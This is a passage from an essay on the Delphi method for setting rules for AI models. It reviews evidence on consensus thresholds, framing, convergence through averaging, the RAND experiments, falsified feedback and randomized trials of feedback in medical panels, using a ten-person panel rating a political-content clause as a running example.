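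Such a list can omit important outcomes, as happened in rheumatology. OMERACT, the field's main body for standardizing trial outcomes, first met in 1992 and initially developed its lists without patients. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) reports that fatigue emerged as a major outcome in rheumatoid arthritis when a 2002 workshop considered patients' perspectives. OMERACT's procedure was not a pure Delphi, but a Delphi can have the same problem. However many times a panel rates pain and swollen joints, its ratings can't reveal that fatigue should have been on the list. One-shot consultations have the same weakness, as when OpenAI asked people to judge responses to prompts it had selected beforehand.

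In an open first round, panelists may suggest a hundred overlapping items. Someone then has to merge and reword them, which gives the steering group back much of its influence. The round still leaves a record of what people said before anyone edited it.

### Scales and consensus rules

How people express a judgment also affects what it appears to be. In six experiments with 719 people, reported in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that people can reverse their judgment of which of two actions is more moral when the researcher changes the task, even though the two tasks should be equivalent.

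Delphi researchers met a related problem early on. In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's 1975 collection, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer measured how much a panel valued various transport goals by having its members rank the goals, rate them, and choose between them two at a time. The three methods produced different scales. The same panel also received false feedback in another experiment.

Suppose all ten panelists rate clause A at 9, clause B at 8 and clause C at 2. The ratings show two popular clauses and one unpopular one. A ranking shows only the order of the clauses, not the size of the gaps between them. In paired comparisons, A beats B by ten votes to none, and B beats C by the same margin. The usual way to turn such votes into a scale treats a lopsided vote as a sign of a large difference, so the small gap between A and B looks as large as the gap between B and C. A developer with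 room for two clauses would choose A and B under all three methods, but one who wanted to know whether C was worth including at all would need the ratings.

The consensus rule adds another choice. The panel of ten gave the political-content clause ratings of 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9. Here is what the developer's original rule and three plausible alternatives make of them:

| Consensus rule | The panel's figures | Result |
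|---|---|---|
| At least 70% rate the clause 7 to 9, and fewer than 15% rate it 1 to 3 | 80% and 20% | Fails |
| At least 70% rate it 7 to 9 | 80% | Passes |
| The median is at least 7, and the middle half of the ratings spans no more than two points | 8, and 7 to 9 | Passes |
| At least 75% rate it 8 or 9 | 60% | Fails |

Fixing the rule in advance keeps the developer from picking the one that gives the preferred answer, but it doesn't make the rule less arbitrary. Sinha and colleagues add that a cut-off score doesn't show how strongly the minority feels, so there may be a serious dispute despite an apparent consensus. They want researchers to publish the whole distribution of ratings. None of the 15 studies reported the results for every outcome in every round, and only seven gave the distribution for each outcome in the final round.

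A sharp threshold also increases the effect of chance on the result. Under the original rule, the clause passes if one of the two dissenters moves from 3 to 4. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, about half of the ratings changed within a week. If half of those changes were upward, each dissenter would have about a one-in-four chance of rating the clause higher the next time, and the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.75², or 44%. This figure is rough, since their study used a seven-point scale and asked about killing. Still, if the supporters didn't lower their ratings, the clause could easily pass in the second round even if the developer had sent out the same questionnaire with no feedback.

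### Do more rounds correct a slanted question?

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, under favorable conditions, whether people who reconsider an item see through a leading question. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This half took nearly twice as long as the rest.

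In this study, neither reflection nor expertise weakened the effect of framing, even among philosophers who claimed expertise on framing itself. In a version of the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky program when the options mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when they mentioned lives saved. The result may not apply to Delphi studies, because participants reflected for a minute rather than the week they might have between rounds, and they didn't see anyone else's arguments. But it is evidence against the idea that telling people to think harder is enough to make them correct for wording.

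Answers did change when people saw the opposite wording. Participants who answered a "saved" question right after a "die" question, or the reverse, split more evenly than people who saw that second wording first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman treat this order effect as one more bias, and it may only reflect a wish to look consistent. But it suggests that describing the choice differently can change people's answers even when thinking longer about the original description does not.

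Extra rounds can therefore help if panelists can change the item. Nasa and colleagues recommend open comments in the early rounds because they help expose slanted wording. They also recommend setting rules for revising statements in advance and using a methodologist from outside the steering group. In the panel of ten, a dissenter might write that "persuasive political content" covers both a candidate's speech and an anonymous attack on her opponent, and that she objects only to the second. The developer could then split the clause and might find that everyone accepts the speech. A one-shot survey with a comment box would collect the same complaint, but the developer would need another round to find out whether the new wording resolved it.

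When a question is rewritten between rounds, support may rise from 80% to 100% without any panelists changing their minds, because the two rounds used different questions. If the panel is large enough, the developer can give half of the members the old wording in the second round and the other half the new wording, and compare their answers.

Many Delphi studies send an item back unchanged, so any slant in its wording remains, and convergence makes that slant harder to notice. The ten ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so a framing effect of 0.22 standard deviations would shift the mean by half a point on the nine-point scale. The standard error of the mean, which indicates how far chance is likely to have moved it, is about 0.7 points, so a careful reader of the first-round result would allow for an error larger than the one the wording caused. If the spread then halves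 over the next two rounds while the wording stays the same, the standard error, calculated in the usual way, falls below 0.4 points, but the half-point shift remains. The result would then look too precise to contain an error of that size, but a second panel given the opposite wording could converge just as closely on a different number.

### What a retest can separate

A retest group rates the same items again without feedback, which shows how many ratings would have changed anyway. If 20% of the ratings change in that group and 35% change among people who saw the median, the feedback probably accounts for only the extra 15 percentage points.

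The comparison is especially important for dissenters. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one later, because chance helped make the first one extreme. Other people's ratings become more extreme, so the spread of the whole group need not shrink. But an organizer who follows only the people who started at 3 will usually see them move toward the majority, and may mistake this for persuasion.

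A retest can't show why people changed their answers when nobody gave them feedback. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say their questionnaire may have measured steady views badly, or the views themselves may have shifted with mood and circumstances. People may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which can make their views look steadier than they are. For this reason, Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the layout, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong renamed the characters in their dilemmas.

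A retest also can't detect a slanted question, because people who react to the slant the same way both times will look stable. To detect the slant, the developer has to vary the wording, either between two groups or for the same people at different times. If the same people see both wordings, some would have changed their answers anyway, so the developer also needs to know how many change when the wording stays the same. A panel of ten is too small for these tests, but the developer could test two wordings and a repeat of each in an ordinary survey before convening the panel. The developer would then know roughly how large a change between rounds has to be before it is worth explaining.

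## Why do answers converge, and are the converged answers more accurate?

Answers in Delphi panels usually end up closer together than they began. The panelists may have learned from one another, but their answers would also converge if they merely averaged them. Researchers have mostly studied accuracy with questions of fact, where they can compare each round's answers with the correct answer.

### What averaging does to a panel

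In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the American statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members keep replacing their opinions with a weighted average of everyone's. In the simplest version, each person gives a weight s to her own last answer and the rest of the weight to the group mean:

new answer = s × old answer + (1 − s) × group mean

A person with an s of 1 never moves, and a person with an s of 0 adopts the mean at once. If everyone has the same s, the mean doesn't change, because the new mean is s times the old mean plus (1 − s) times the old mean. Each person's distance from the mean and the standard deviation both shrink to s times what they were.

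Here is the panel of ten with an s of 0.5, so that everyone moves halfway to the mean of 7.1:

| First rating | Number of panelists | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.05 |
| 7 | 2 | 7.05 |
| 8 | 3 | 7.55 |
| 9 | 3 | 8.05 |

The standard deviation among these ten people falls from 2.17 to 1.08. (The 2.3 quoted earlier is an estimate for a wider population.) The clause now passes because the two 3s have risen to about 5, even though nobody has offered an argument and the panel's mean rating is still 7.1. The eight supporters' average has fallen slightly, from 8.1 to 7.6.

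Real people are less uniform than those in the model, and many don't change their answers at all. But the model shows how much convergence an organizer could see even if nobody learned anything about the clause.

### Better guessers, same guess

Suppose that the ten numbers are guesses instead of ratings. The panelists are estimating how many of a town's nine councillors used a language model to write their last leaflet, and the true number is 5. For any set of guesses, the following identity holds:

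average individual squared error = (group mean − truth)² + variance of the guesses

In the first round, the average individual squared error is the group estimate's squared error plus the variance, 2.1² + 4.69, or 9.10. When everyone moves halfway to the mean, the variance falls to a quarter, about 1.17, and the average individual squared error drops 39%, to 5.58. The group's estimate is still 7.1, which is wrong by 2.1. If the panelists kept averaging until they all said 7.1, the average individual squared error would fall by more than half from its original value, but the group's estimate would be no more accurate.

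So the useful comparison is between the group's first answer and its last. Participants may become more accurate in later rounds without the group's answer improving, in which case their gains are no reason to hold those rounds.

Since a variance can't be negative, the identity also guarantees that the mean's squared error is no larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. Dalkey (1969), in *An Experimental Study of Group Opinion*, called this sort of advantage a "near-tautology". It is a good argument for pooling people's answers, but not for asking in rounds, because a one-shot survey pools them too.

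### Movement that nobody caused

The drift of extreme ratings toward the middle on a retest, known as regression to the mean, follows a simple formula. If a group's average and spread stay the same between two rounds, and its first and second answers have a correlation of r, then the best prediction of a person's second answer is:

mean + r × (first answer − mean)

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 for moral dilemmas. At that correlation, a panelist who rated the clause 3 on a panel with a mean of 7.1 should rate it about 4.4 the next time, even if she has seen no feedback. The calculation is the averaging rule with the correlation, r, in place of s.

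Averaging shrinks the panel's overall spread, while regression to the mean leaves it about the same. But the spread can also shrink without panelists influencing each other. People in the early RAND exercise converged without feedback, and the spread also falls if dissenters stop replying.

Dalkey found a similar pattern in accuracy. Groups improved most on the questions where they had started furthest from the truth, and when a group was already very accurate, any change was likely to make it less accurate. An organizer who repeated only the questions that had gone badly would therefore tend to see an improvement whatever happened between rounds, which is another reason to compare the panel with a retest group.

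### What happened at RAND

Dalkey and his colleagues ran the main series of tests in 1968. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They wanted questions that the students didn't know the answer to but could make an informed guess about. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers. Between rounds, the students usually saw only the median and quartiles of the previous round's answers.

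Dalkey compared the group's median before and after feedback on 220 questions. It became more accurate on 89, less accurate on 51, and didn't change on 80. So when the median changed, it improved 64% of the time, and losses didn't outnumber gains in any of the eleven groups he compared. This is decent evidence that feedback helped. But Dalkey conceded that the improvement was much less dramatic than the convergence. Individual scores rose far more than group scores, and he attributed much of that rise to people with outlying answers moving toward the median, as we would expect from the error identity.

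Two of the experiments tested whether people would have improved just by answering again. Each used 20 questions:

| What happened between the first two rounds | Median better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day's wait, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Median and quartiles (comparison group for the day's wait) | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Half an hour's wait, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Neither group without feedback improved. Both then saw the usual medians and quartiles before a third round. The half-hour group got better on nine questions and worse on five, while the other group got better on six and worse on six. Dalkey therefore overstated the result when he wrote that the same groups showed "definite improvement with feedback". With 20 questions per group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. At most, the table shows that rethinking alone did not improve accuracy. More time to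 think didn't help much either. Errors were lowest when students had about 30 seconds per question and slightly higher with a minute or two.

Sharing reasons did not appear to make the answers more accurate. In one experiment, students whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers had to give their reasons, and the whole group read a summary of these before the third round. A control group went through the same rounds without seeing any reasons. Dalkey concluded "unequivocally" that the reasons had not made the group more accurate. In another experiment that circulated reasons, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that, though this experiment had no control group.

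These results are evidence against the idea that reading other people's reasons generally improves a judgment, but they are weaker evidence when applied to rules for AI models. The students could not look anything up, so if nobody in the room knew much about African telephones, the summary contained mostly guesses. Dalkey suspected that there was little to gain from "piling opinion on opinion" and that hard information might work better.

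### A fact and a percentile

Dalkey also worried that panelists were using the median as a target. The further their answers were from the median, the more they changed them, and distance from the truth had a much weaker effect. He described these as two forces, the pull of the median and the pull of the true answer, and wanted to weaken the first without losing the second. One idea was to tell each panelist only how her answer ranked in the group, as a percentile. She would learn if her answer was unusually high or low, but not what number to move to.

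Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tested the percentiles and the hard information, again with 20 general knowledge questions. Groups that got percentiles did no better than groups that got the median and quartiles. But when the researchers added one relevant fact to the median and quartiles, accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount, and people changed more of their answers.

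This is the most useful RAND result for choosing between one round and several, but it doesn't clearly favor several, because the organizers could have supplied the fact before the first round. A developer would most want to see a comparison with a group that got the fact at the start and answered once, but the test didn't include one. A second round has a clearer advantage when the organizers can't tell which fact people are missing until they see the first answers.

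Instead of paying for a second round, a developer could hire twice as many people and ask them once. Dalkey drew imaginary groups of different sizes from the students' answers and found that the average group error was still falling at 29 members, the largest size he tried. But adding people doesn't remove a mistake that most of them share, and he found that the groups' errors were well above what chance alone would have produced.

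RAND had invented Delphi for forecasting, so Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, tested whether it worked as well on predictions as on almanac questions. They gave eight groups of about 20 people 40 questions about the near future, and could later score 32 of the questions. Delphi was at least as effective on these as it had been on almanac questions. The study also retested a result from one of the 1968 experiments, in which students who gave a low, a middle and a high estimate instead of a single number improved on ten questions between rounds and got worse on only one. This time, half of the groups gave three estimates, and their results did not differ significantly from those of the other groups.

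RAND went on to try value judgments too, but those experiments couldn't measure accuracy.

### Who has to move

In DeGroot's model, the group's answer can improve only if some people give more weight to the mean than others do, because the mean then shifts toward the answers of those who give it less weight.

Feedback improves the group's answer if the people who know less change their answers more. On the panel of ten, suppose the two people at 3 move halfway to the mean and the other eight keep their answers. The mean rises from 7.1 to 7.51. If instead the eight move halfway and the two stay, it falls to 6.69. If the true number of councillors is 5, the first change makes the group's answer worse and the second makes it better. If the true number is 8, the effects are reversed.

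Writers on Delphi call this explanation the "theory of errors". (Dalkey later used the same phrase for the practice of treating experts' answers like readings from an imperfect instrument.) The explanation comes from a pattern in the 1968 data. Dalkey divided the students on each question into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate, so when the swingers moved toward the group's average, the average moved closer to the holdouts and usually closer to the truth.

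The theory doesn't explain all of the improvement. If the swingers had only moved toward the average, the group could never have become more accurate than holdouts who started out ahead of it. But the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts on 94 questions in the first round and on 125 in the second. Movement toward the median can't explain a change in the median either, because it changes only if some people cross it. Dalkey inferred that the groups had some leftover information that they used in the second round, though he couldn't explain how.

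The theory also depends on people having some idea of how much they know, and the evidence for that is mixed. Students who rated their own confidence or competence highest were not more accurate than the whole group in any of the 1968 experiments that tested this. According to Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, writing in Linstone and Turoff's collection, however, later RAND work found an advantage when the highly confident group was reasonably large. Being far from the median predicts changes in people's answers much better than their self-ratings do.

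On almanac questions, that is often good enough. Someone who thinks Africa had 4,000 telephones is both far from the median and badly informed, so it helps when she moves toward it. On the political-content clause, someone far from the median may be well informed. One of the two panelists who rated it 3 might be an election official who has spent years dealing with manipulative leaflets and knows more about them than the other eight put together. Ordinary Delphi feedback would still give her the most reason to feel out of place.

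### When the popular answer is wrong

Questions with a tempting wrong answer show what can happen when the majority is badly informed. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) had 52 students answer five questions ten times each. The options for each question were a right answer, a wrong answer and "I am not sure". Between rounds, the students saw how others had answered, but not who gave each answer or why. In two of the four sessions they saw everyone's answers, and in the other two they saw only some people's. A right answer earned 10 tokens, "I am not sure" earned 6 and a wrong answer earned nothing, which discouraged guessing.

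One question was a well-known puzzle about four cards, each with a number on one side and a color on the other. The visible sides are 3, 8, red and brown, and the solver must decide which cards to turn over to test the claim that every card with an even number is red on the back. Most people are drawn to 8 and red. The right answer is 8 and brown, because an even number behind the brown card would disprove the claim, while nothing behind the red card could. In the first round, 25% of the students got this right and 46% confidently got it wrong. After nine rounds of feedback, 27% got it right.

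On a film trivia question, only 37% knew the answer at first, but most of the others admitted they didn't know, and just 8% chose the wrong option. Feedback raised the share of right answers to 78%. On a third question, an arithmetic puzzle, whichever answer was more common at the start of a session became the group's answer by the end.

Girard and colleagues found that the students who learned were mainly those who had first said they weren't sure. About half of them reached the right answer, compared with a quarter of those who had started out wrong. The experiment had no control group without feedback, and students had only 30 seconds for each revision, which is little time to reconsider a logic puzzle. Many Delphi panelists have days, but if they see only a histogram, the extra time gives them no more information to work with.

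Most Delphi questionnaires would hide this difference, since a panelist with no view has to pick a number like everyone else. A developer could let people answer "not sure" in the first round. If most of those who later support a clause first answered "not sure", their support depends heavily on which side happened to be ahead.

### Critics and scorekeepers

Harold Sackman, who also worked at RAND, argued in *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) that companies and governments should abandon the method until experiments had established that it worked. He examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, including those of the American Psychological Association. He complained of vague questions, snap judgments on complex issues, unsystematic selection of experts, and results from "experts" that were often indistinguishable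 from those of laypeople. He thought the supposed consensus in Delphi studies was "manipulated group suggestion".

Two replies appeared the following year. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was a way to gather deliberative judgment, not a scientific instrument for collecting data. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor, but blamed the people who ran them.

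Goldschmidt's defense is a good reply to the complaints about vague questions and badly chosen experts, because a careful organizer can avoid both. It doesn't answer the charge of group suggestion, because showing people the group's answer is part of the method, and Dalkey's own data had shown how strongly they responded to it. Coates's reply is harder to assess. If a Delphi on the political-content clause isn't supposed to be accurate, its defenders still have to say what would count as failure. Sackman recommended "demonstrably superior" questionnaire techniques without comparing their accuracy with Delphi's. Like Delphi, a better questionnaire would still lack an external check on value judgments.

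His demand for experiments was reasonable, and researchers have partly met it. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the studies that had compared Delphi with other ways of combining judgments. Some compared it with "statistical groups", whose members answer once, separately, and have their answers averaged. Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 of these studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. If the methods were equally accurate and each of the 14 decided studies were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time.

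A statistical group is a one-shot survey, so this is the most direct evidence that extra rounds can improve a group's answers to factual questions. But a tally of wins doesn't show how large the gains were or separate the effects of feedback from those of answering again. Rowe and Wright also warn that the results are hard to generalize because laboratory versions of Delphi differ in important ways from the original idea. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published alongside the review, adds that there were few validation studies and that these often didn't describe the relevant conditions.

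*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) examines when people improve their answers by revising them. It treats the chance that someone revises an answer as depending on the person, the situation, the method, and their interactions. Bolger had used the same approach in a 2011 study of Australian rules football forecasts, which examined whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or simply induces consensus. The 2023 experiment, also on forecasting, varied how many other opinions people saw. People were more likely to change their forecasts when the group was small or large than when it was in between, but group size had no effect on how much the changes improved the forecasts. The number of people who revise their answers is therefore a poor measure of how much a round has improved accuracy.

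Wright and Rowe conclude in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* that changing one's opinion after hearing from a group is most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and the minority opinion has some protection. Anonymity partly protects dissenters, but a summary that omits their ratings weakens that protection. On the panel of ten, a summary giving only the median and quartiles would omit them.

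### Is agreement a sign of accuracy?

Organizers often treat close agreement as a reason to trust the result. At RAND, when the students' first answers, given before any feedback, were close together, the group's median tended to be nearer the truth, although the correlation was only 0.26. Dalkey and Brown found a significantly stronger relationship on short-range predictions. In *Wisdom or Madness*, however, Cooke (2025) used data from expert panels whose estimates researchers could later check, and concluded that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

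Agreement after feedback is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement in the first round. Dalkey found that the groups' errors were larger relative to their spread in the second round than in the first, and wrote that "too much convergence has occurred". In the example of the councillors, the first-round standard deviation of 2.17 was a fair indication of the error, which was 2.1. After two rounds of averaging, the standard deviation is 0.54, but the error is still 2.1.

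A developer that wants to report how certain its panel was should therefore publish the first-round spread next to the final one.

### Stopping when the answers settle

If agreement is a poor goal, organizers need another rule for ending a Delphi. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed stopping when the distribution of answers stops changing, whether or not people agree. Under this rule, organizers would stop if the panel stayed split eight to two from one round to the next, and they would treat that split as the result.

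In their experiment, which Linstone and Turoff published in 1975, 21 people rated the importance of nine transport goals from 1 to 9 in successive rounds. The measure works like this:

1. Count how many people chose each rating in the two rounds.
2. Take the difference for each rating, ignoring plus and minus signs, and add up the differences. For the fifth goal, the total was 12 between the first and second rounds.
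3. Divide by two, because one person who moves from 4 to 6 changes the count at both 4 and 6. That leaves 6 changes.
4. Divide by the number of people. Six out of 21 is 28.6%.

Between the second and third rounds the total was 4, which makes 2 changes, or 9.5%. The researchers counted a goal as stable when this percentage was below 15%, so the ratings for this goal had settled by the third round, as had those for seven of the others. On the remaining goal the change grew from 24% to 33%, and a developer who got this result would need to find out what people still disagreed about.

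The 15% limit came from the same experiment. About 15% of the people who had already chosen the most popular rating moved away from it in the next round, and the researchers took this as the amount of movement to expect when opinion isn't really changing. They admitted that no statistical theory supported the limit. It is also rather lenient, because the 15% counts every person who moved, whereas the stability measure counts only net changes. If one panelist goes from 3 to 8 while another goes from 8 to 3, the measure registers no change.

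Stopping a Delphi when the ratings are stable preserves disagreement only if the dissenters keep their ratings. Suppose that both dissenters on the panel of ten keep their 3s and nobody else changes their rating either. The change is 0%, and the developer stops after the second round with the disagreement on record. Now suppose that everyone moves halfway to the mean each time and gives the nearest whole number. The changes are 50%, 20%, 20% and 0%, so the developer stops after the fifth round. By then all ten ratings are 7 or 8, and the dissent has disappeared.

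A developer would do better to set the limit using a retest group and to track individual panelists' ratings as well as the totals. The developer could then see whether the ratings had settled because people had made up their minds or because the last two dissenters had moved to 7.

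## Do people change value judgments for reasons or to match the group?

After the almanac experiments, RAND tried Delphi on values. In *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, Dalkey and Rourke (1971) had two groups of UCLA students list what mattered to them in higher education and in the quality of life, then rate the items. Most of the resulting histograms were roughly bell-shaped, and results were highly correlated across groups and rating methods. Between rounds, the students changed about as many answers and converged about as much as people did on factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi procedures suit values as well as facts.

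The first two results are useful. A single hump means that the students hadn't split into two camps, so an average describes them fairly. The correlations suggest that another group of UCLA students would have produced similar ratings, though people from a different background might not have. The third result supports the conclusion much less. Dalkey and Rourke had no true answers to check the ratings against, so they could measure only convergence, and students who just averaged their ratings would have converged too. They also conceded that earlier studies hadn't established which factual questions make a fair comparison, since performance varies widely with the type of question.

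To judge the convergence, we need to know why people changed their ratings. A panelist who gave the political-content clause a 3 and has heard no argument may still take a median of 8 as a sign that she has missed something. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called this informational influence in 1955. Or she may move because she dislikes standing alone, which is normative influence. Either way, she is conforming, because she has moved toward the group's answer without learning anything about the clause. Anonymity protects her only from normative influence.

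### Falsified feedback

Researchers can isolate the effect of a group's ratings by showing participants false ones. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer did this in their transport experiment with a class of 21 people. In the first round, the class gave the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low a mean rating of 6.14 out of 9, with fairly good agreement. Before showing the class this result, the researchers redrew the histogram to give it a much lower mean. They attached no comments, so the class saw no argument for a lower rating.

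In the second round, several people moved toward the false mean. The histogram changed by a net 8 of 21 people (38%), more than for any other goal. The researchers then showed the class its real second-round ratings, and many people moved back up. According to the researchers, the third-round ratings looked much like those from the first round, but were slightly lower and stayed that way.

The researchers' explanation for the return was that the class believed it had started out with low ratings, so the real second-round ratings looked like a move upward. People who had lowered their ratings could then go back to their original ones without ending up far from the group. If this is right, they had never stopped believing in their original ratings. The averaging model can't explain the return, because people who only averaged would have stayed where the false histogram had brought them.

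The return was less complete than the researchers' description suggests. Their stability figures show a net change of only three people between the second and third rounds, so the third histogram must still have differed from the first by at least five people. But the false feedback had little lasting effect on the mean, which had dropped by only 0.28 points, to 5.86, by the fourth round. The means of four of the eight goals with true feedback changed by more.

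In a questionnaire at the end, people whose third-round ratings were close to the most popular one tended to be less satisfied with the process and to report more trouble giving and taking ideas through the feedback. The researchers couldn't tell which was cause and which was effect, but they worried that anonymity had encouraged people to "capitulate, but only on paper", and that these people might later return to their original views and resent any program built on the result. Nobody asks an anonymous panelist to defend a rating she doesn't believe in. The pace of the experiment probably made this worse, because the class completed three rounds in one two-hour session, and people wrote few comments and saw mostly histograms.

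In the transport experiment, only one goal had falsified feedback, and no group saw the true numbers for it. A 1977 doctoral experiment at Portland State University had a better design. Two groups of 30 US Air Force officers answered a factual Delphi with 30 statements. Each group received false statistics on a different half of the statements, so every statement had a comparison group. Other officers took part in a similar study of values. The false statistics were highly effective at moving answers to the intended value, and extra rounds strengthened the effect. Officers who received them also became less confident overall.

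Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from false group feedback. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked people with more than enough mathematical training to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, and gave them a false group answer. Most moved toward it, and repetition again strengthened the effect. This time, their confidence mostly rose over the rounds. A developer therefore can't use panelists' confidence to tell whether the feedback has misled them.

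These experiments show that an organizer can steer a panel's answers with numbers alone. Extra rounds don't protect against bad feedback, because a panel can converge on an answer the organizer invented.

The experiments don't prove that the participants were insincere or foolish. An officer who thought that 29 colleagues had given their honest opinion had good reason to consider it, and may have revised his own in good faith. The experiments also don't show how much of the movement in an honest Delphi comes from the numbers, because the researchers chose false values well away from people's real answers, whereas most members of an honest panel are already near the median.

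### Whose ratings people see

Researchers who intend to use a panel's results can't falsify its feedback, but they can randomize which true numbers each person sees. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues did this in three medical Delphi panels, reported in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (2016). Patients and health professionals rated items from 1 to 9. One panel was choosing the outcomes that every trial of colorectal cancer surgery should measure, another was doing the same for breast reconstruction, and the third was choosing what to tell patients before surgery for cancer of the esophagus.

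In the second round, everyone saw their own first rating. Half of the participants also saw a summary of the ratings from their own group only, either patients or professionals. The other half saw summaries for both groups side by side. The summary was the mean rating or, in the breast study, the percentage of people who had rated the item 7 to 9. The researchers then checked patients and professionals separately for consensus, using the same 70% and 15% rule as the developer with the panel of ten.

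Seeing the second set of ratings didn't make people change their answers more often or by a larger amount. In most groups, people changed about half of their ratings either way. But it did affect which items they kept. Depending on the study and the group, between 3% and 22% of items passed under one kind of feedback and failed under the other. Patients and professionals also agreed more often about what to keep when they had seen each other's ratings:

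| Delphi | Agreement after seeing own group only | Agreement after seeing both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Esophageal cancer surgery | 65% | 78% |

(Agreement here means that both groups kept an item or both dropped it.)

In one example from the colorectal study, patients seem to have simply deferred to professionals. Patients gave passing blood a mean rating of 7 in the first round, while professionals gave it 5. Of the patients who then saw only other patients' ratings, 79% rated it 7 to 9 in the second round. Of those who also saw the professionals' ratings, only 55% did, and the outcome fell short of the 70% threshold. This is troubling if trials are meant to measure what matters to patients, because the patients had read no argument for changing their minds.

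A second example from the same study points the other way, and neither deference nor a wish to fit in explains it. Professionals gave the number of lymph nodes removed a mean rating of 8, while patients gave it 7. Yet only 56% of patients who saw the professionals' higher rating called the outcome essential, compared with 74% of patients who didn't see it.

Chance may explain part of both the 24-point gap for passing blood and the mismatch in which items passed. Each arm had only about 43 patients, so the standard error of the difference between arms is around 10 percentage points. Among 46 items, we should expect about one gap that large even if the feedback had no effect. No trial had two arms with identical feedback, which would have shown how many items pass in one arm and fail in the other by chance. For about a third of the mismatched items, the two arms differed by less than five percentage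 points. The rise in agreement is better evidence, because it appeared in all three studies.

Brookes and colleagues knew of one earlier trial of this kind, published in 1999. Campbell and others randomly assigned doctors and health care managers to see either their own group's ratings of quality measures or the whole panel's. In that trial too, the feedback affected which measures people judged valid.

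MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, found no meaningful difference between the strategies. They asked 118 patients and 56 professionals to rate 79 outcomes for prostate cancer. In the second round, participants saw their own group's ratings, both groups' ratings separately, or a combined figure. Agreement between patients and professionals was about 90% with the first two kinds of feedback and slightly lower with the combined figure, but it had been almost the same before anyone saw feedback. Seeing another group's ratings can do little to bring the groups together if they already agree, so the trial doesn't contradict the earlier results. Those results were also weaker in the breast study, where patients and professionals had agreed on most items from the start.

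For a behavior specification, the choice of whose ratings to show participants would matter most on the disputed clauses. If a developer showed ordinary users the ratings of its own policy staff, users might drop items that only they would have thought to defend. Showing staff the users' ratings, on the other hand, might correct an oversight. The randomized trials can't distinguish people correcting a mistake from people giving in to the other group, because both narrow the gap between the groups.

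### What people say changed their minds

MacLennan and colleagues also asked everyone who changed a rating to explain why. Of the 110 people who answered, 51% mentioned having had time to reflect, and 33% mentioned other people's scores.

*"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (Fish, MacLennan and colleagues, 2020) combined part of these data with two other cancer Delphis and sorted 2,298 stated reasons for changing scores. Time to reflect was again the most common, at 23% of the reasons that could be classified. Vicarious thinking, which means trying to see an outcome's importance from someone else's point of view, was second at 21%. In about two-thirds of the vicarious thinking cases, people said that other participants' scores had influenced them.

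If people reported their reasons correctly, much of the change in their ratings didn't depend on feedback. People who only need time to reflect can get it by answering the same questionnaire a second time. None of the three Delphi studies had a group that repeated the questionnaire without feedback, so we don't know how many ratings would have changed with reflection alone.

The answers about other people's scores are harder to interpret. "I saw the others' scores" could come from someone who had thought hard about what patients go through or from someone who had copied a number. In half of these answers, the person didn't specify whose scores had mattered. But 103 answers mentioned patients' scores in particular, and nearly all of these came from professionals. This suggests that many professionals treated patients' scores as information about living with the disease, rather than just matching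 the group. A score can reasonably be used that way, although a patient's explanation would be more useful.

Fish and colleagues conclude that their findings support Delphi over a single questionnaire "where building consensus is the objective". Even the gain in consensus was modest. The number of outcomes that reached consensus rose from 12 to 14, 11 to 13 and 9 to 13, on lists of 56 to 79 outcomes, and one of the additions had not been on the first-round list.

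They also acknowledge that people can report only why they believe they changed a score, and may prefer a respectable explanation such as "I had time to reflect" to "I didn't want to be the odd one out". People's reports therefore probably understate conformity, though nobody can tell from these data by how much.

### Arguments without numbers

If the numbers cause the convergence, removing them should reduce it. *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (2016) tested this on a working expert panel. Before the second round, half of the experts received summary statistics and other panelists' reasons, while the other half received only the reasons.

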